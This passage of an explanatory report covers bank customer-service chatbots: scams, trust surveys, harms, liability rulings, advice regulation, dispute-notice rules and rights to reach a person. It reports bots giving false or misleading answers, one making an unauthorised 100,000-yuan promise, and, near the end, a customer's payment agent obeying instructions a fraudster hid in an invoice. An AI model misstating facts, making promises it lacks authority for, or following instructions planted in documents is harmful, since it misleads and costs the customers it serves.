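Fraudsters can also set up fake company chatbots. In May 2022, scammers sent emails that appeared to come from the delivery company DHL and led to a chatbot that asked for extra shipping costs. According to the CFPB, the conversation seemed trustworthy because it included a CAPTCHA and a photograph of a damaged parcel.

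Customers who regularly prove their identity in a bank's chat window may find the same request normal in a fake one, though the bank's bot doesn't cause this kind of fraud. They can avoid most of the danger by opening the chat from inside the bank's app, never from a link in a message.

A program can also pose as a customer to extract information from the bank's bot. The CFPB warned that bots may follow their security rules and still fail to detect a suspicious pattern of requests. It gave no example from a bank.

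### Surveys of trust and preference

In August, Crosman (2026) reported for American Banker that experts think banks have work to do to make their chatbots credible (*Consumers don't trust banks' chatbots. Can this be changed?*). In October, Sandle (2026) described Canadians as willing to ask AI banking questions but keen to have a person's advice on important decisions (*Canadians embrace AI for banking questions, but human advice still wins*).

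Surveys with published samples had similar results. Consumer Reports, in its *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), and the consultancy Deloitte (2025) asked Americans about bots they had used. DECTA asked about trust as well as blocked payments. TD Bank Group's Canadian survey, described in Wealth Professional's *Most Canadians still prefer human advisors over AI for financial advice*, covered banks' use of AI more generally.

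| Source | Sponsor | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Reports | Consumer Reports | 4,073 US adults, September–October 2025 | 46% had met a financial firm's chatbot; of these, 36% felt positive and 42% negative |
| Deloitte | Deloitte | 2,027 US bank customers, January 2025 | Mostly positive ratings, but 74% preferred people for routine queries |
| The Paypers | DECTA | 1,506 consumers | 5.4% trusted a chatbot to solve a financial problem; 65.2% wanted a person |
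| Wealth Professional | TD Bank Group | 2,501 Canadian adults, February 2026 | 59% were comfortable with AI answering quick questions about fees or products |

The two American surveys, by Deloitte and Consumer Reports, seem to conflict on whether customers like the bots. Deloitte says its positive ratings mainly concern simple tasks, which may explain much of the difference. Deloitte's respondents were also all bank customers answering online, while Consumer Reports used a panel designed to represent all adults.

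Many people would choose a person even for a task that the bot does well, so their preference doesn't prove that the bot performs badly. Customers also may not want a more capable bot. Only 35% of Consumer Reports' respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with a chatbot that could access their account and fix a billing problem. But a bot without that access can only explain the problem or pass it on, which is what many customers complain about.

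The Canadians' reasons for distrusting AI match the harms fairly well. They most often named inaccurate information (61%), privacy and security (55%) and a lack of accountability (54%), according to Insurance Business' *Canadians embrace AI for routine finances but want humans for big decisions*. Ipsos reported in *Canadians Are Embracing AI For Everyday Financial Tasks* that 59% were comfortable with banks using AI if there was meaningful human oversight.

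In a later survey of almost 2,600 US bank customers, Deloitte found that 46% trusted the accuracy of banking recommendations from ChatGPT and similar tools, while 79% trusted information on their bank's own website. A closed-domain bot falls somewhere between these two sources, and neither figure measures how much customers trust it.

### What customers gain

A chatbot can answer many customers at once, at any hour. For someone who wants to know whether her salary has arrived, this is better than waiting in a queue. Among Deloitte's respondents who preferred chatbots to people, 78% cited quick responses as a reason and 69% cited the bots' ability to handle simple queries. The CFPB accepted that bots can be useful for basic enquiries.

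Some customers may also find it easier to tell a program about money trouble than a person. A man who has missed two loan payments can ask what happens next without hearing anyone's reaction. This is plausible, but it needs evidence beyond intuition, and it helps him only if the bot can then offer something practical, such as a payment plan. The non-profit Commonwealth surveyed 3,000 Americans on low to moderate incomes. In FinTech Weekly's *Earning Trust in the Age of Generative AI*, it argued more broadly that newer bots could offer this group tailored support if people trusted the bots enough to use them.

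Human service was also poor in several of these cases. Mr H spent hours calling numbers where nobody was available. The man with the debt collection notice had tried phoning before he used the chat. If those firms had switched off their bots without hiring anyone, their queues would have grown. It is fair to compare a chatbot with the service the firm would otherwise have paid for, which may not have been prompt or helpful.

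### The harms ranked by strength of evidence

1. Doom loops have the best evidence. An ombudsman upheld a case in which the bank admitted that its bot had not understood a request for a person, and the complaints and DECTA's survey point the same way.
2. Failure to register a dispute or complaint comes next. The same decision establishes it for a complaint, but in the examples of disputed payments the "agent" may have been human.
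3. Failure to respond to a known disability appears in one ombudsman decision, again Mr H's, and staff were at fault as well as the bot.
4. Wrong answers certainly occur, as the benchmarks and the banks' own error rates show. The missing link is a documented case in which a false statement by a bank's bot led to a fee.
5. Exposure of personal data rests on one large breach through a chatbot supplier, at a ticket seller.
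6. Impostor bots rest on one described scam, which imitated a delivery company.
7. Poorer service for people with limited English has a convincing mechanism, but the only direct test is small and lacks a published comparison with other customers.
8. Missed bereavements and frauds in progress come last, with no documented case, although a single missed fraud could cost a customer more than all the compensation in these ombudsman decisions combined.

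## Legal duties, liability and the right to reach a person

A Canadian tribunal and a German court have held firms responsible for false statements by their chatbots, though neither firm was a bank. Customers have a weaker claim to reach a human agent, which depends on where they live and, in the European Union, on whether they have signed a contract.

### Who answers for a wrong statement?

The best-known case concerns an airline. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. According to the part of the answer reproduced in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But it also linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought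 two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for the lower fare within a week, but Air Canada refused. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed out the link.

The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, and that it had been careless in making it. He also had to prove that he had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

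Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this as a claim that the bot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or a fixed page. The link to the correct rule didn't help the airline, because customers had no reason to check one part of its site against another.

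Rivers calculated that the two flights should have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement rate, and awarded the difference, C$650.88. With interest and tribunal fees, the total came to C$812.02.

The decision has little force as precedent. It came from a small claims tribunal and, as Business Law Today notes, isn't a court decision. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told fellow legal academics that it was a low-level ruling with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also argued the case badly, relying on its contract terms without supplying them. A bank's lawyers would be unlikely to repeat that mistake.

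It is also unclear whether Air Canada's chatbot used an LLM. American Banker's *AI use in customer service faces legal challenges that could hit banks* described the bot as hallucinating, but Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. The false answer could have been a pre-written one that was out of date. The tribunal's reasoning would apply in either case, so a bank doesn't avoid liability just by using pre-written answers.

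In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany issued a ruling that covers the technology in more detail. The chatbot of Aesthetify, a company that offers beauty treatments by two doctors, falsely told a user that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued and has published the judgment.

Nobody disputed that the texts supplied to the bot were correct on this point. Aesthetify argued that the bot worked autonomously and that nobody could tell why it had given the answer. The court replied that the company had chosen to use the bot and could control it. As evidence of this control, the court cited how easily the company had fixed the fault by adding a new instruction and a filter that suppressed the German word for a medical specialist. The filter would presumably also block true statements that other doctors at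 the practice were specialists. The court held the company responsible even though it had hired an outside developer, because it was liable for its contractor.

Aesthetify also argued that consumers know AI makes mistakes. The court found no evidence of this and thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's. It added that the company would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if customers distrusted such answers. This reasoning would make it harder for a bank to rely on a small notice saying that its bot may be wrong. The court left open whether a firm is liable if a user provokes the false answer with a leading question.

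The court ordered the company to stop making the claims and pay €260 in costs, but it awarded no damages to any customer. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final in June, because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

A chatbot's promise raises a different question from a false statement of fact. Suppose Helen's bot says, "We will refund your £30 fee", although the bank's rules don't allow it. The customer could try to hold the bank to this promise under the doctrine of apparent authority, which *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses. The doctrine can bind a firm to a promise if the firm led the customer to believe that whoever made the promise was allowed to make it.

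The Hangzhou Internet Court in China has rejected one such claim. Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, reported that a chatbot gave a user the wrong location for a university campus, insisted that the answer was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it wasn't. The court held that the offer didn't express any legal intent of the developer. The user was asking a general AI platform about a university the developer didn't run, so the case is a poor guide to cases where a bank's chatbot promises to refund the bank's own fee.

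English courts have not yet settled these questions. Young (2026) points out in *When chatbots mislead* that the traditional law of misrepresentation depends on human intention and agency. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce began consulting in January 2026 on a legal statement about liability for harm caused by AI. The barristers' magazine *Counsel* also treats it as an open question how far a firm's duty extends when a chatbot gives information or advice without a person in between.

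DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no US decision like the Canadian and German ones. But a 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the system caused the harm or whether it was foreseeable.

No court appears to have held a bank liable for a false statement by its own bot. British customers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can award compensation without deciding which legal theory applies, as it did over NatWest's bot. But they need to show that the error affected them. In decision *DRN-5671811*, a Barclays employee read a customer an inaccurate script, which he said had been wrong for ten years. The ombudsman accepted that banks should give information that is clear, fair and not misleading, but awarded the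 customer nothing because he had spotted the mistake immediately.

### When does information become regulated advice?

In Britain, an authorised firm generally gives regulated investment advice when it makes a personal recommendation. This means recommending a particular investment and either presenting it as suitable for the customer or basing the recommendation on her circumstances. Ordinary cash savings accounts fall outside the definition, so if Helen's bank stops its bot from choosing one for her, it is mainly following its own policy. To choose a fund for her, the bank would need permission to give investment advice and would have to check that the fund is suitable.

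A chatbot with access to a customer's account can more easily cross the line from information into advice. "This fund invests in shares" is information wherever it appears. "With £20,000 sitting in cash, you could do well in this fund" uses the customer's circumstances, and may be advice even if the chatbot says it isn't.

Since 6 April 2026, British firms have been able to offer targeted support, which falls between information and individual advice. The FCA's *Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions* (2025) describes it as suggestions designed for groups of consumers with common characteristics. The regulator estimates that the existing markets for advice and guidance underserve about 23 million people. Firms need specific permission to offer targeted support, and according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it covers only investment products and pensions.

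The United States has no equivalent category. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest, a broker that recommends a security or investment strategy to a retail customer must act in her best interest. Whether a message is a recommendation depends on the facts, including whether she could reasonably take it as a call to act and how closely it is tailored to her. Investment advisers, who are paid for advice about securities, owe a broader fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 to serve the client's interests throughout the relationship.

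Three versions of Helen's savings question show how these rules set the bot's domain:

| Question | Britain | United States | What the bot can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How does your savings account differ from your fund?" | Information | Usually general education | Answer from approved documents |
| "What do you suggest for people with £20,000 in cash who won't need it for ten years?" | Targeted support, if the answer suggests an investment | Possibly a recommendation, especially if it names a fund | Give the suggestion prepared for that group if the bank has permission; otherwise refer her |
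| "Should I move my £20,000 into your fund?" | Calls for a personal recommendation | Calls for a recommendation or investment advice | Pass her to an adviser |

An older kind of bot suits the middle question well. The bank defines the groups and prepares the suggestions in advance, so the software only has to ask Helen enough questions to place her in a group and give her the matching suggestion. An LLM could ask the questions more naturally, but it might also mention her daughter's wedding next year and adjust the suggestion for it. The bank would then be close to giving individual advice.

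American regulators also consider conversations as a whole, so several messages that aren't recommendations individually can together count as one. A US broker's bot therefore needs a check that covers more than the latest reply. BlackRock's researchers found this kind of gradual advice much harder for an LLM to detect than an explicit recommendation.

Firms have been slow to take up targeted support. Panayi (2026) reported in *'Slow start' expected for targeted support as rules go live* that only 19 firms were using the FCA's pre-application service in January. Royal London, a pensions and insurance company, was among the first to get approval.

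The FCA also wants to make individual advice simpler. Its *Simplifying the pensions and investment advice rules* (2026) opened a consultation that ran from 25 March to 22 May. It gives the example of a client who wants to put a single lump sum into one investment as a case where simplified advice might help. This is close to Helen's third question, so the proposals could make it possible for a future bot to answer it, provided the bank also gets the advice right.

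A general-purpose assistant can answer the same question without these restrictions. *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, but tools built specifically to give financial advice probably within it. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett (2026) argues that this conclusion needs serious scrutiny, but accepts there are legal complications.

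Many customers don't know about the difference. In an FCA survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who invested or were thinking about it, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated. If Helen's bank won't answer her question and she asks ChatGPT instead, she may get a useful answer, but she will probably have no ombudsman to turn to if it is wrong.

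### When must a message trigger a process?

Under US law, a customer who reports a payment error can start a deadline for the bank, even if she doesn't use the word "dispute". Regulation E covers electronic transfers from bank accounts, including debit card payments, and Regulation Z covers credit cards:

| | Regulation E | Regulation Z |
|---|---|---|
| Form of notice | Oral or written | Written, sent to the address for billing errors |
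| Customer's deadline | 60 days after the bank sends the statement that first shows the error | 60 days after the bank sends the first statement that shows the error |
| Bank's first deadline | Investigate within 10 business days | Acknowledge within 30 days |
| Final deadline | Usually 45 days, if the bank credits the account provisionally | Two billing cycles, and no more than 90 days |
| Undelivered goods | Not covered | Covered |

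In both cases, the notice must let the bank identify the customer and her account, and must explain, as far as possible, what she thinks is wrong. She doesn't have to cite the regulation, so "I never got the sofa" could be enough explanation for a credit card dispute if the message reaches the right place. For a debit card, she would have to rely on the card network's rules, because Regulation E doesn't cover a merchant's failure to deliver.

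A customer can probably give notice of an error under Regulation E by telling a chatbot, unless the bank has named another channel for such notices. The official commentary allows a bank to accept them only at a telephone number or address it has disclosed, provided it has reasonable procedures for referring customers who try to give notice another way. A bot that recognises the report can either log the error or give the customer the right number. If it sends an article about pending payments instead, the bank has neither recorded the error nor referred the customer, which is a problem whichever channel it has chosen.

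The rules for credit cards are stricter. A chat message counts as written notice if the bank's billing rights statement says that the bank accepts electronic notices and names the chat as a way to send them. Otherwise the customer may need to write to the billing error address. Suppose the bank sends a customer's statement on 1 March, so her 60 days to give notice of an error end on 30 April. She tells the bot about a disputed charge on 20 April, gets a friendly reply and waits. If she learns on 5 May that the bank doesn't accept notices by chat, she may have lost her rights under the billing error rules.

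Reporting a stolen debit card is more urgent. A customer who tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised transfers. After that, the limit rises to $500. If she doesn't report unauthorised transfers on her statement within 60 days, there may be no limit on her liability for later ones.

Suppose a customer discovers on Monday that her card has been stolen and tells the chatbot, which doesn't understand. The thief takes $400 on Thursday, and she reaches a person by phone on Friday. If Monday's message counts as notice, she owes nothing, because she reported the card stolen before the thief took the money. If only Friday's call counts, she could be liable for the whole $400.

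Regulation E favours a customer who reports a lost card to a chatbot. She gives notice when she takes the steps reasonably necessary to provide the information, whether or not a particular employee receives it. The regulation lists notice in person, by telephone or in writing. A typed message looks like writing, though the regulation doesn't mention chatbots. Her case would be stronger if the bank had invited customers to report lost cards in the chat, and if she had kept a screenshot.

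Under British rules, too, a complaint can be any oral or written expression of dissatisfaction that alleges financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience, so a firm can't insist on a form. This helps explain why the ombudsman thought NatWest should have logged its customer's complaint from the first chat.

### Is there a right to a person?

The clearest right to reach a person is in EU Directive 2023/2673, which governs financial contracts that consumers conclude at a distance, for example online. Member states have had to apply national laws based on it since 19 June 2026. If a firm uses online tools such as chatbots or automated advice, it must provide a human being when a consumer asks for one before signing the contract. That person must use the same language as the pre-contract information given to the consumer.

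After signing a contract, a customer has the right to reach a person only "in justified cases", which the directive doesn't list. A customer who discovers she misunderstood an exclusion in her new insurance policy has a plausible case. It is less clear whether someone whose card payment fails three years after she opened the account can rely on this right, because it mainly concerns explaining contracts. Some products, such as consumer credit, have their own EU rules on explanations, which apply instead.

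The EU's general data protection law gives a separate right to human intervention when a firm makes a significant decision by automated means alone. This right could cover a loan refusal, but wouldn't normally cover a chatbot that keeps sending the same unhelpful reply.

Britain's Consumer Duty is broader but less specific. Since July 2023 it has applied to products on sale, and it requires firms to support retail customers in a way that meets their needs, including those of vulnerable customers. Firms mustn't put unreasonable barriers in the way of customers who want to complain, switch or use what they have bought. The duty therefore covers support long after the contract begins, but it doesn't require firms to provide a human agent on request.

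The Santander customer who wanted his full card number couldn't get it through the chatbot, so he telephoned, then hung up after about three and a half minutes in the automated menu. The Financial Ombudsman Service found that the bank hadn't treated him unfairly, because he had other options. It thought the menu would most likely have connected him to someone if he had waited. He could also have logged in to see the number, or walked to a branch 10 to 15 minutes away.

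Putting a customer through to a person doesn't always satisfy the bank's obligations. Payment Expert (2026) reported on a complaint against Revolut by an extremely vulnerable customer who needed help with gambling safeguards. Staff told him about options he already knew of and passed him between teams that couldn't help. The ombudsman awarded him £400 and questioned why Revolut hadn't permanently closed his account, which it had the power to do.

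Hong Kong's banking regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, issued guidance on customer-facing generative AI in August 2024. Under this guidance, banks should, as far as practicable, let customers opt out of the AI and ask for human intervention. A bank that can't offer an opt-out should give customers a way to have the AI's decisions reviewed. A bot that only sends curated answers isn't generative AI, so the guidance wouldn't give its users the same option.

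American customers have no general right to a human agent. A 2010 federal law requires banks with more than $10 billion in assets to respond promptly when customers ask for information about their accounts. In 2023, the CFPB interpreted this law as limiting unhelpful chatbots as well as long waits. It withdrew that interpretation in May 2025, but the law remains in force. In 2024, the CFPB announced plans for a rule that would let customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but it did not issue the rule before its leadership changed.

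The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2025, would require companies to disclose the use of AI in customer service and to transfer customers on request to a person in the United States. The bill mainly targets telephone service and offshoring, so how much it would help someone stuck in a typed chat would depend on the final wording.

| Rule | When a customer can ask for a person | Legal force |
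|---|---|---|
| EU Directive 2023/2673 | Before a distance contract; afterwards in justified cases | Binding through national law since 19 June 2026 |
| UK Consumer Duty | No fixed right; the firm's support must meet her needs | Binding since July 2023 |
| Hong Kong guidance | When a bank uses generative AI with customers, as far as practicable | Supervisory guidance since August 2024 |
| US law on information requests | No fixed right; large banks must answer requests about her account | Binding, but without the CFPB's 2023 interpretation |
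| US call centre bill | On request, if it becomes law | Proposal introduced in July 2025 |

An EU-style right to reach a person would help Helen most with her savings question, if she were about to open an investment account. It would help less with the unrecognised card payment, because she needs a person much sooner for that.

### Must the bot identify itself?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that deal directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, no later than their first interaction. The duty does not apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, so a chat window labelled "AI assistant" may need little more explanation.

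The disclosure duty falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. But a bank can become the provider if it commissions a system and puts it into service under its own name. Simple menu bots may fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Customers could then use a menu bot without being told it is a machine, though they are more likely to mistake a sophisticated assistant for a person, and that assistant would still require disclosure.

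Disclosure matters most when the bot hands over to a person. If both reply in the same window, the customer should be able to see when the person takes over. In the disputes described earlier, it was unclear whether the "chat agents" were software or staff.

US law is patchier. California forbids using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. That rule covers a bot posing as a human salesperson more clearly than one answering a question about a late fee.

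### Who supervises the bot?

In Britain, the FCA applies its existing rules to AI. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that the FCA would supervise banks' AI agents under the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime, which makes named executives responsible for parts of a firm. Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, told Professional Adviser in October 2026 that the regulator would not call for new legislation (*FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). Firms also remain responsible for AI they buy from others, a position close to the Hamm court's.

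The FCA has reviewed whether these rules will be enough. Its Mills Review, published in July 2026, made seven recommendations. The first was to secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter, the boundary of what the FCA regulates. In *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), A&O Shearman expected the regulator to examine that boundary within three to six months and to leave the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime unchanged. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the review's view was that AI systems should be able to pass complex or sensitive cases to people. That would support a handoff requirement, but the review doesn't create one.

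In October, the FCA published examples of how firms use AI, including how they test results across different groups of customers and prepare for service disruptions, but added no new requirements. In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy AI agents in financial services.

American supervision has weakened. The CFPB, whose 2023 report described the harms of bank chatbots, withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. It had already told staff it would halve its examinations of firms. In July 2025, Congress cut by almost half the maximum the bureau can draw from the Federal Reserve. Regulations E and Z remain in force, but examiners are now less likely to question a bank whose chatbot ignores a dispute.

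The US banking agencies updated their guidance on model risk in April 2026. Such guidance sets out how banks should test their models independently, record their limits and monitor them in use. The new version reportedly excludes generative AI. If so, examiners have a detailed standard for an intent classifier but not for an LLM. Banks must still manage an LLM's risks under their general duties. They could apply the same tests to it, but they would have more room to decide how much testing is enough.

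### AI agents that customers bring themselves

Customers may soon ask their own AI agents to deal with the bank. The FCA commissioned a survey of 5,026 consumers in April 2026, EconoTimes reported. One in five said they were likely or certain to use an AI tool that carried out tasks by itself under preset instructions, if one were available. Only 40% recognised that they would have no formal route to compensation after advice from a general-purpose tool.

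Responsibility differs when customers use their own AI agents, because the bank didn't choose the software and can't correct it. US banks' terms in late 2026 make customers liable for these agents' mistakes. Suppose a customer tells her agent to pay an $80 electricity bill and it pays $800. If the bank's own bot had made this mistake, she could point out that the bank chose it, set its instructions and decided what checks to run. With her own agent, the bank may have seen only a valid login and a properly formed payment.

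However, the bank's terms can't settle every case. Federal law doesn't allow customers to waive their rights under Regulation E, and a bank can't increase customers' liability for unauthorised transfers because they were careless. It is harder to say whether the $800 payment was unauthorised. If a customer gives another person access to her account, the regulation generally treats that person's transfers as authorised until she tells the bank to stop them, even if they exceed her instructions. That rule was written for people, and how it applies to software is unsettled.

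The bank could reasonably argue that she gave the agent access and should bear the risk. She could answer that she authorised only one $80 bill, and her case would be stronger if a fraudster had hidden instructions in the invoice her agent read. If the bank enforced a spending limit on the agent's access, it would prevent many of these disputes by blocking payments like the $800 one. The FCA plans to work with firms, other regulators and AI companies on a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, but it has set no deadline.
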